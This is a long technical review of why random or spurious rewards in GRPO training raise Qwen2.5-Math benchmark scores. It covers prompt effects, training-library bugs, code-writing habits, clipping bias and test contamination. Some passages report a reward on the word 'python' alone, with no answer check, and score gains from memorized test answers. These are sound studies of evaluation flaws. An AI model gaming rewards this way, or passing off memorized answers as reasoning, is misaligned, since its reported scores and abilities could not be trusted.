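A prompt filled with meaningless text can produce most of the same improvement without any training. In a blog post, the Spurious Rewards team put each test question into a passage from \lipsum, a LaTeX command that prints filler text for testing page layouts. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training on coin flips did.

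The filler also beat the prompts from SimpleRL-Zoo and *A Sober Look*. This makes it hard to treat 64.3% as the model's true starting score, since even a carefully standardized test used a prompt that did worse than filler. The team had looked for a prompt that scored well, so some of the 19.4 points may come from choosing one that happened to score high. But filler text can't teach a model mathematics, and the weights stayed the same, so the model must already have been able to produce the extra right answers.

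This doesn't prove that random rewards and filler text work the same way inside the model. But a new training method that raises Qwen's score by 15 or 20 points over its score with the default prompt has gained no more than a paragraph of meaningless filler text did.

### Faulty code in the comparison method

The baseline in a paper is often an older method rather than an untrained model, and its score can also be too low. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that software bugs had weakened the standard method in a group of papers.

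The standard method first trains the model to imitate expert solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then improves it further with reinforcement learning. Newer "mixed-policy" methods blend the two stages, and several papers reported that blending works better. These methods learn from a stronger model's solutions, so they aren't self-improvement in the strict sense, but their reported gains are also calculated by subtracting a baseline score.

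The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Training software often can't fit a full batch of examples into GPU memory, so it processes the batch in small pieces. It adds up the gradients from all the pieces (gradients show how each weight should change) and then updates the weights once. DeepSpeed can save more GPU memory by running that update on the CPU. Since September 2024, the code for this had passed on only the gradients from the first piece. If a batch had eight pieces, seven of them had no effect on the model, and the software gave no error.

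The smaller bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed. The framework averaged the error within each piece of a batch and then averaged those averages, although the pieces contained different numbers of tokens. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 1.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average of 2.0, the correct average per token is 1.9. This method gives 1.5, because each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

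Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B after supervised fine-tuning. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one of general knowledge:

- both bugs present: 48.3%
- only the averaging bug fixed: 49.1%
- only the DeepSpeed bug fixed: 53.4%
- both fixed: 54.0%

Training with separate software that doesn't use DeepSpeed gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the repaired code was correct. The mixed-policy methods had run in that software, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the scores they were compared with.

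With working code, the two-stage method averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2% for the best of five mixed-policy methods. The difference was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, at 43.7% against 21.5%. Earlier work had also used a simplified prompt for Llama because the model was thought unable to follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning it followed the full prompt, so the apparent limit was probably a result of poor training.

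Poor training settings can weaken a baseline even without a bug. In the paper on SRFT, the strongest of the five methods on Qwen, the SFT baseline was trained with a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that baseline, it averaged 48.3%, against 53.8% with the usual settings. The usual settings cut SRFT's lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

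SRFT still scored higher than the corrected two-stage method on a set of science and general-knowledge tests (62.5% to 59.9%). For two of the five methods, Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm that the original baselines had used the faulty code. They also accept that mixed-policy training might help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, which none of the papers had tested.

The same bug could make a self-improvement method look worse than it is. A loop that fine-tunes a model on its own solutions with the affected DeepSpeed code would discard part of its training data, which would lower the score after training. Changing the prompt or answer checker would not reveal the bug, which is why Limozin and colleagues recommend repeating results in independently written software.

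## Skills the base model already had

A low starting score leaves room for a large gain but doesn't explain where the extra correct answers come from. The model may already have had a good problem-solving method that it used only some of the time, and training may just have made it use that method more often. Shao and colleagues identified code reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python in its solutions, as a candidate for such a method.

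### Python that nobody runs

Before training, 65.0% of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python, although the model could not run programs. One question asks for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The model writes out the distance formula and then a short program to calculate and print the distance. It also writes the program's output, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 16 digits. Then it goes back to the formula, gets √(36 + 81) = √117, and answers 3√13.

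The program wasn't needed here because the final answer comes from the algebra at the end. Shao and colleagues count any response containing the word "python" as code reasoning, so the label includes both solutions that rely on the code and solutions where the code contributes little.

The guessed output can also be wrong. Asked to write 999 in base six, the model wrote a sensible program but gave its output as 4323 instead of 4343. When the researchers changed the number to 1000, 998 and 100, the model still wrote Python and got all three right. When they reworded the questions to be about counting objects using only the digits 0 to 5, it stopped using code. Whether the model writes code seems to depend on the wording of the question as well as the mathematics.

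Shao and colleagues suspect that the model saw many worked solutions with code during pre-training. Lambert suggests in Interconnects that some of that material may have been MATH questions with the numbers changed, which would make it hard to distinguish this skill from memorization.

### How much a change of method could add

The model got 60.9% of its answers right when it used code. For answers in words alone, the paper gives 35.0% in a table and 28.0% in the introduction. Only one of these fits the overall score of 49.4%:

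- 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 35.0 = 51.8%
- 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%

The table's figures for three other models do reproduce their starting scores, so the 35.0% is probably a mistake.

During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6%. Suppose each method stayed exactly as accurate as before and only the mix changed:

gain = (0.956 − 0.650) × (60.9 − 28.0) ≈ 10.1 points

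Using the 35.0% figure would give 7.9 points. Either way, the result is less than half of the 21.4 points the model gained. Even if the model had used code in every answer, this calculation would put its score at 60.9%, about ten points below the 70.8% it reached.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that code works equally well on all questions. If the model had been using code mainly on the easier questions, switching to code on the harder ones would add less than 10 points.

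### Which questions improved

Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 questions by the method the model used before training and after 150 training steps. On average, 58.3% of the gain came from questions where the model switched from words to code.

That average covers all five rewards, including ground truth, and the rewards differ a lot. The paper's percentages and totals are detailed enough to recover the number of extra right answers in each group:

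| Reward | Extra right answers | Words to code | Words both times | Code both times | Code to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 144 | 36 (25%) | 62 | 14 | 32 |
| Majority vote | 135 | 68 (50%) | 29 | 24 | 14 |
| Incorrect label | 121 | 71 (59%) | 18 | 28 | 4 |
| Format | 110 | 83 (75%) | 8 | 21 | −2 |
| Random | 78 | 64 (82%) | 16 | −9 | 7 |

Switching to code accounted for more of the gain when the reward had less to do with the right answer. The format and random rewards could be ranked in either order, since neither depends on the answer itself. With random rewards, the model got slightly worse on the questions it had always answered in code.

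Before training, the model doesn't seem to have reserved code for easy questions. After training, it got 69% to 81% of the questions it had switched to answering in code right, depending on the reward, compared with 58% to 72% of those it answered in code both times. The 10-point estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

When the model was trained with correct answers, by contrast, the share of code rose at first and then fell, to 47% by step 150. By then the model was right on 82% of the questions it answered in words and 74% of those it answered in code, so the untrained model's better method was apparently no longer better after good training. Shao and colleagues take the return to words as a sign that the model learned something real from correct rewards.

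The code itself may not have caused the improvement. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and the researchers noticed that answers with code often avoid this problem. A model that switches to code may therefore improve because it finishes answers it would otherwise have spoiled by repetition. The researchers tried a reward that was 1 unless the response repeated some string more than ten times. This reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, while other models gained little or got worse.

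### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

A more direct test is to change how often the model uses code and see whether its score changes too. Shao and colleagues first did this without training, by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in points | Usual score on MATH-500 | Forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2% | 60.4% |
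| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The sentence helped the two models that were already good at code reasoning and hurt most of the others. It also helped Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never used code on its own, but that model started at only 3.0%.

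For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one opening sentence that mentioned code gave a gain of 15 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards. This isn't strong evidence for the code explanation, because the filler text gave a larger gain of 19.4 points. Many prompt changes improve this model, so some of the 15 points may have nothing to do with Python. A comparison with an opening sentence of similar length that didn't mention code would have helped to settle this.

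In the second intervention, the researchers trained the models with a reward of 1 for any response containing the word "python" and 0 for everything else. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers used code. The two Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced sentence, while the other models improved little. Training that rewards a single word and never checks the answer can therefore appear to teach mathematics.

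Finally, they tried forbidding code. A response had to meet the original condition for a reward and also avoid the word "python". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were mixed:

- Format: the gain disappeared, as the code explanation predicts.
- Incorrect label: the model improved as much on MATH-500 as it had with code allowed. On AMC and AIME it still improved, but by less.
- Ground truth: the model still improved.

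The incorrect-label result is the biggest problem for the code explanation. About 59% of the gain from rewarding incorrect labels had come from questions where the model switched to code, yet the model gained just as much on MATH-500 when training discouraged code, so it must have had another way to get those answers. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward may also encourage other useful habits, such as less repetition, and they don't claim that code reasoning explains the whole gain.

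The format result is also less clear than it looks. The added rule pushes the model away from code, the method that was working best, rather than holding its use at 65%. The harm from that could cancel out a real gain from better formatting.

The researchers didn't report this test for random rewards, where the code explanation matters most. It would be hard to do properly, because rewards given only to answers without code are no longer random.

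### Models that do better without code

Some models usually answer with code even though they score lower when they do. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers and got 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of its answers in words. OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98.0% of its answers and scored 21.0% with it and 40.0% without. The scores for answers in words are rough because they come from only about 39 and 10 answers, respectively.

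Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by an average of 30.6 points with the rewards that changed its method, and 93.9% of that gain came from questions where it switched from code to words. Training OLMo2-7B-SFT on format or incorrect labels normally lowered its score. When the training also forbade code, the score rose by 8.9 points with format and 5.5 points with incorrect labels.

So the same explanation covers opposite changes in behaviour, as long as the model ends up using the method it is better at. But Wu and colleagues found a case that doesn't fit. In their runs, Qwen2.5-7B used code in 89.1% of its MATH-500 answers before training. Correct rewards cut this to 12.4% and incorrect labels to 28.1%. Random rewards raised it to 94.2% and format rewards to 96.7%, yet the score went up in both runs, even though code is supposedly the model's worse method. Recovery from a bad chat template could explain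 these gains, since the template alone lowers this model's score by more than 25 points.

Llama's improvement is also hard to explain by code alone. The model improved on the Operation puzzles with random rewards, but it used no code on them before or after training.

### Matching the model to the task

Wu and colleagues propose a broader explanation. In *Mirage or Method?*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, they argue that existing skill at a task, by whatever method, explains several other surprising results besides the gains from unreliable rewards. They call the fit between model and task model-task alignment, and measure it with pass@k. For each problem they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

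pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the sample are all wrong. For example, if 2 of 16 answers are right, pass@4 for that problem is 1 − 1001/1820 = 45%.

The researchers tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted both as strong matches for two logic tests, Operation and Counterfactual, and as weak matches for the other logic tests. For mathematics, they counted Qwen as a strong match and Llama as a weak one. Operation and Counterfactual are important to the argument because the researchers found no sign that either model had seen the questions before.

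Besides unreliable rewards, voting and training on a single example, they looked at learning only from mistakes, where the trainer ignores right answers and just makes wrong ones less likely. The table shows the change in score, in points:

| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 (strong) | Llama, Operation (strong) | Qwen, SynLogic (weak) | Llama, SynLogic (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, full method | +30.2 | +15.6 | +41.1 | +20.2 |
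| Random rewards | +16.7 | +8.8 | +8.7 | −0.8 |
| Voting on the test questions (TTRL) | +21.3 | +23.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| One selected example | +24.4 | +8.8 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Wrong answers only | +27.9 | +6.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Right answers only | +29.5 | +8.8 | +23.3 | +12.2 |

Learning only from mistakes worked almost as well as the full method on mathematics, but had no effect on SynLogic. This may be because the method needs a model that already produces some correct answers. When nearly all of a model's answers are wrong, making one less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. Correct rewards worked in all four columns.

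The pattern is fairly convincing, but the sorting into strong and weak matches is less so. Wu and colleagues don't give a cutoff for pass@k, and ordinary accuracy wouldn't produce the same groups. Qwen started at 45.2% on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, which they class as a weak match, but at only 27.2% on Operation, which they class as a strong one. Without a cutoff fixed in advance, the idea is hard to use to predict results for a new model or task.

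Wu and colleagues report that training on a single selected logic puzzle raised Qwen's score on Operation from 27.2% to 69.2%, even though Qwen never solved that puzzle in 300 steps of training. If every answer received zero reward, training should not have changed the model. The 42-point rise therefore suggests that the 27.2% may be another starting score measured too low.

### When the skill appears

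If random rewards only bring out existing skills, they should not help a copy of the model saved before it had those skills. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the earliest copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later copies improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains only once the model had entered mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused data.

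The researchers then compared a copy from the end of pre-training, which scored 2.5%, with one from early in mid-training, which scored 13.5%. They trained each copy 16 times, using the same written answers and coin flips for both. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. Only the models differed, so the quality of the answers can't explain the gap.

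These runs varied widely. With answers written by the earlier copy, the later copy reached 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. So the result shows what random training can occasionally bring out of a model, not a reliable improvement.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a mid-training copy went from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%. Neither version included a problem to solve, so the model can't have learned mathematics from the questions. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out behaviour that training could strengthen.

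Starting accuracy poorly predicts which models will improve with training. Two copies of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5%, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

Other controlled studies trace the effect of reinforcement learning to earlier training. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data and found that reinforcement learning made their outputs converge on one dominant style from that data. Models of different sizes converged on different styles, even when trained on the same mixture.

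*Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes learning to choose a method from getting better at using it. The researchers taught some models to reason forwards from the start of a problem, some to work backwards from a known result, and some to do both. Reinforcement learning helped the models taught one method handle longer problems, but they levelled off at about 50% or 60%. The models taught both did better because they learned which method to use for each type of problem. This further gain depended on earlier training in both methods, but the progress on longer problems was a real improvement in using a method.

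Reinforcement learning may also combine existing skills into new methods. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an artificial language in which they knew all the training data and could check every step. With correct rewards, the model first became more reliable at simple steps, then combined them into valid, reusable shortcuts. This happened only if pre-training had already taught it to organize the simple steps into procedures.

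## How the training algorithm can raise scores without information

A model's useful habit becomes more common only if something in training favours it. Correct rewards can do this because the habit leads to more right answers. Rewards assigned by coin flip go to good and bad habits equally often, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points when trained with them. Researchers have therefore looked for a cause in the training algorithm, GRPO.

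When coin flips determine the rewards, every answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one of the same size, so its expected advantage is zero. The update multiplies each advantage by the change in weights that would make that answer more likely. Because the coin flips don't depend on the answer, this product also averages to zero.

When the reward carries no information, each update still moves the weights in a random direction, so the score of a single run can change a lot. Over many runs, the rises and falls should roughly cancel, so a consistent gain suggests a bias in the algorithm.

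### How clipping creates a push

Shao and colleagues traced the bias to clipping, which had limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. The trainer updated the weights eight times for each round of answers. At the first update, every token's ratio of new to old probability was 1. By the eighth, seven updates based on other answers had changed the model, so some tokens were already outside the limits when the trainer first used their answers.

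For a token with ratio ρ and advantage A, the clipped objective is:

- if A is positive: A × min(ρ, 1 + ε)
- if A is negative: A × max(ρ, 1 − ε)

A positive advantage therefore stops pushing the token up once ρ passes 1.2, and a negative one stops pushing it down once ρ drops below 0.8. That gives three cases:

| Ratio of new to old probability | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average push |
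|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | pushes up | no effect | up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | pushes up | pushes down | zero |
| Above 1.2 | no effect | pushes down | down |

When the ratio ρ is inside the clipping limits, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average, as they would without clipping. Below the limits only the upward pushes remain, and above them only the downward pushes. The average gradient is therefore +μ∇ρ below the limits, zero inside them and −μ∇ρ above them. Here ∇ρ is the direction of weight change that raises the ratio, and μ is the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of a positive advantage. For coin-flip rewards and groups of 16, μ is about 0.48.

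Clipping makes a reward with no information always push a token's probability back towards its old value. It isn't obvious why this should improve a model's performance in mathematics.

### A likely token and a less likely one

*Reasoning or Memorization?* illustrates the proposed explanation with two tokens. The first had a probability of 0.85 when the model wrote its answer. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore only push this token's probability up, if it falls below 0.68. The second token started at 0.5, so its limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Its probability can cross either limit, and clipping pushes it back in both cases.

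Shao and colleagues compare a token with probability 0.85 to one with probability 0.02, whose clipping limits are 0.016 and 0.024. A lucky run of rewards can raise the rare token's probability by only 0.004 before clipping stops the upward push, while the common token's probability can rise by 0.15. The researchers conclude that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already tends to write. This helps if the model's usual behaviour is good, as with Qwen2.5-Math's code reasoning, and otherwise does nothing useful.

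*Reasoning or Memorization?* uses the same argument to explain why random rewards worked on MATH-500 but not on newly generated arithmetic problems. It reports that correct answers typically have a high probability on MATH-500, which it attributes to contamination, and a probability of 0.5 on its ten-step arithmetic problems.

The example leaves out the tokens that compete with the likely one. If the likely token's probability rises from 0.85 to 0.90, the total for the rest falls from 0.15 to 0.10. If they fall in proportion, each drops to two-thirds of its old probability, below the lower clipping limit of 0.8 times that value. By the formula, clipping then pushes them up, which pushes the likely token down. In this case, that starts once the likely token passes 0.88. The derivation therefore proves that clipping creates a push, but not that the push favours likely tokens overall.

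Shao and colleagues tracked the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its training answers. With random rewards and clipping, this average rose during training, and so did the model's use of code. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly constant.

### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues also removed the effect of clipping in three ways:

- They switched it off in the code and kept eight updates per round.
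- They put all 1,024 answers into one batch, so the trainer made a single update while every ratio was still 1.
- They generated only 128 answers per round, again with a single update.

None of the three versions reproduced the 21-point gain or the rise in code within 650 steps. The researchers then repeated the experiment with several random seeds, which set the sequence of random numbers a program uses. On average, only the runs with clipping improved.

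Scores stayed flat in the versions with a single update per round, but this could partly reflect too little training. These versions made only an eighth as many updates, so their 650 steps contain as many updates as about 81 ordinary steps, and random rewards were slow to raise scores even in the standard setup.

Switching clipping off in the code is a fairer comparison because the number of updates stays the same. Those runs were very unstable, but some reached high scores, so clipping made the gain dependable in these experiments but was not required for it. Shao and colleagues suggest that noisy updates may strengthen a useful behavior by accident.

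Random updates could have such a large effect because a habit like writing code or following the template affects many questions at once, so one lucky change can raise the overall score. If the updates changed the model's behaviour on each question separately, the changes would mostly cancel out over 500 questions.

### Algorithms that follow the reward more closely

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the training algorithms. An algorithm that follows the reward faithfully should leave the score unchanged when the reward is a coin flip. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms, two of which should pass this test.

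RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. If three of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each of the three gets 1 − 2/7 ≈ +0.71 and each of the others gets 0 − 3/7 ≈ −0.43. RLOO uses no clipping and does not divide by the standard deviation, and its average update equals the true gradient of the expected reward.

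REBEL fits the model to pairs of answers so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards. When the rewards are coin flips, that difference is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is otherwise zero, so the best fit on average is no change.

With random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left the score flat, while the two algorithms that use clipping, PPO and GRPO, changed it considerably. GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another. RLOO and REBEL did improve the model with correct rewards, so their flat scores can't be explained by updates too small to have an effect.

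Oertell and colleagues then tested the algorithms on a problem without language, a two-armed bandit, in which a program chooses repeatedly between two options. Both options gave the same average reward. GRPO shifted the program towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, the basic method behind RLOO, had no such tendency. This is good evidence that GRPO can favour likely choices even when they are no better than the alternatives.

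Besides clipping, GRPO differs from RLOO in dividing by the group's standard deviation. Clipping is the more likely cause of the score gains, because the division doesn't depend on which answers were rewarded and so can't create a preference between answers when the rewards are coin flips.

The drop in score with one seed is harder to explain. If clipping reliably strengthened Qwen's good habits, GRPO should have raised the score both times. The bandit result shows the direction of the bias in a simple problem, but in a language model, random variation between runs may be larger than the bias.

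### Clipping on one token in a thousand

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation. They trained with the same model, questions, learning rate, group size and clipping limits as Shao and colleagues. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%, or about four tokens in an answer of 4,096.

The scores also counted against the clipping explanation. Several runs improved with clipping switched off, while some runs with clipping got worse. The team then tightened the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones all ended near 70% regardless of the limit. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about the same on MATH-500 without its chat template, so the successful runs may only have regained the score the model loses when the template is used.

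Chen and colleagues also calculated a limit on the effect of clipping. With their training settings, the unclipped training term is on average at least 17.15 times as large as the correction that upper clipping makes to it. They conclude that clipping gives no meaningful learning signal.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped pushes mostly cancel over time, while a consistent push from clipping would add up. Suppose the random part of each update has size 17 and the consistent part has size 1. Shao and colleagues' 300 steps contain 2,400 updates:

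- random pushes: about 17 × √2,400 ≈ 830
- consistent pushes: 1 × 2,400 = 2,400

The smaller push ends up almost three times as large as the random part. This is only an illustration. The true ratio could be far above 17, and part of the clipping correction is itself random. But under these assumptions, the random part would be larger after 2,400 updates only if the ratio were above about 49.

The figure of 17.15 also depends on assuming that no token has a probability below one in a million. If the rarest token were ten times rarer, the formula would guarantee nothing. The training runs are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation.

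### More predictable answers aren't always better

Chen and colleagues think clipping affects entropy but does not directly affect accuracy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer has low entropy.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, its entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that clipping raises the probability of the model's usual tokens. But accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in some where it rose, so more predictable output can't fully explain the gains.

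They explain the rise in entropy with a model that chooses between two options. If the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, an unclipped random update reduces entropy on average. Above that, it increases entropy, because the choice is already lopsided enough that random changes tend to even it out. The team estimated the equivalent measure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, using 64 answers to each. On 358 of the questions, the model's choices were lopsided enough for entropy to rise.

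Lower entropy should help only when the model already favours right answers. Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from past AIME exams, which are much harder for it. With clipping, accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data but showed little lasting improvement. In one example, the model became more predictable while its answers got worse. Without clipping, some runs improved and others declined.

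### Do stronger models lose less?

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. If n answers in a group of G are right, a perfect grader gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average reward is n/G. Each right answer's reward is 1 − n/G above the average, and these differences add up to n(G − n)/G. With 12 right answers out of 16, the average is 0.75, each right answer's reward is 0.25 above it, and the total is 3.

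With coin flips, the same total averages zero. The expected loss from using a coin instead of a perfect grader is therefore:

expected loss = n(G − n)/G

The researchers argue that this loss shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so stronger models are more likely to improve. Here is the formula for groups of 16:

| Right answers | Total with a perfect grader | Average total with coin flips | Expected loss |
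|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |

The formula is symmetric, so a model with four right answers loses as much as one with 12, and a model with one loses as little as one with 15. A stronger model loses less only when more than half the answers are right.

Chen and colleagues find that when most answers are right, more of the loss comes from cases where the unrewarded right answers outnumber the rewarded wrong ones. With 12 right answers, the coin on average leaves six of them unrewarded and rewards two wrong answers. With four right answers, it on average leaves two unrewarded and rewards six wrong answers. The mix of mistakes differs, but the average push towards right answers is zero in both cases.

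The main weakness of this explanation is that it doesn't show why a stronger model's score would rise. The expected loss is the entire signal that a perfect grader would have given. A stronger model loses less because it had less left to gain, but losing less doesn't raise its score.

The formula is more useful for explaining how noisy the runs are. The variance of the loss is n(G − n)/4G, which is highest when half the answers are right. Chen and colleagues observed that training fluctuates a lot around 50% accuracy and is noticeably smoother near 70%. The formula predicts a change in the same direction, but the variance at 70% is only 16% lower than at 50%. It also predicts stable training for a model that is nearly always wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues found that weaker models became unstable on harder questions.

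### Gains outside the usual Qwen models

A model's strength could predict whether it improves even if the formula doesn't explain the gains. Chen and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from its stronger R1 model. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards did not help ordinary Llama models.

Without clipping, random rewards raised the distilled model's score on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model also improved, by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In these runs, the early gain didn't require clipping, but clipping may have prevented the later breakdown, as it was designed to do.

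The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. This supports the idea that a model's strength matters more than its family, although Shao and colleagues saw the 1.5B model improve after about 100 steps. The distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B both improved early in training on the AIME problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress.

QwQ-32B is a weak test of whether the effect extends beyond Qwen, since Alibaba's Qwen team made it. The distilled Llama is a better test, but its score might have risen without any improvement in reasoning. Chen and colleagues limited its answers to 8,192 tokens, and reasoning models can lose many points when a limit cuts their solutions short, so learning to finish sooner would raise the score. Comparing the length of its answers before and after training would help check this.

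The researchers also use these runs to argue that contamination can't explain the gains, but their paper is inconsistent on this point. They write in one passage that the distilled model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, and in the appendix that nobody has reported contamination in the Llama family. If the first statement is right, the distilled model's gains could still come from memorized answers.

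### Why the results still conflict

Some of the disagreement may come from different training settings. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues used MATH instead of DeepScaleR, a learning rate one-fifth as high, half the batch size, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. The short limit alone could change which habits helped the model, because a long solution might be cut off before it reached the answer.

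The conflict between Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues is harder to attribute to their settings, which were nearly identical. Chen and colleagues say the main difference was that Shao and colleagues' prompt left out the instruction to put the final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues include that instruction in the default prompt they report using. The two teams' software may also have differed in ways that neither paper describes.

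Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between the two teams. Both found that unclipped runs vary widely, with scores rising in some but not in others. Shao and colleagues stressed the flat average, while Chen and colleagues stressed the runs that improved. With only a few runs per setting, two teams could draw opposite conclusions from the same underlying behaviour.

Neither group has changed its position. Chen and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, and Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in the revision they posted about two months after the challenge. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* locates a switch to recalling answers in particular layers of the model. That finding could be correct under either explanation, because the paper leaves open why rewards assigned by coin flip would cause the switch.

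## Test questions seen in pre-training

A model that has seen a test question with its answer can get the question right without solving it. Random rewards may therefore have raised Qwen's scores by making the model more likely to give answers it remembered.

### How questions get in and why answers stay hidden

Developers pre-train language models on text from across the web, up to 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen family. That text includes GitHub repositories where people keep benchmark problems next to their official solutions. MATH has been public since 2021, so a model from 2024 could easily have been trained on several copies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points out that removing all such copies from a collection this large is very hard, so contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination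 in the model's output.

A model may also fail to give an answer it has memorized. In pre-training, it learned to continue the question with the solution, but a chat template puts other text around the question, which can make that solution less likely. Random sampling can also start the model on a different solution. If training gets the model used to the template, or makes its usual response more likely, the score can rise without the model learning any mathematics. This would explain why Qwen's starting score was so modest if it had already seen the answers, a question raised in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*.

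### Finishing a question from its first part

For *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a team mostly from Fudan University tested models' memory by showing them only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each question. The researchers used greedy decoding and no chat template, then checked whether the model wrote the rest of the question word for word and whether its continuation contained the right answer.

One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Its first 40%, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", could begin many questions. Given only that opening, Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question exactly, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a multiple-choice question about divisors and answered that instead.

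This table shows how often each model completed the question word for word from its first 60%:

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

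The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests make a good comparison because they have the same format, but only the 2024 questions are old enough for Qwen2.5 to have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 2024 questions and none from 2025. When given 80% of each question's text, it completed 17 from 2024 and five from 2025. Llama completed four from 2024 and three from 2025 when given the same share, so a model can sometimes guess a short ending it has never seen.

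The team then counted right answers. These scores also come from greedy decoding without a template:

| Model and test | Whole question | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 53.0% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
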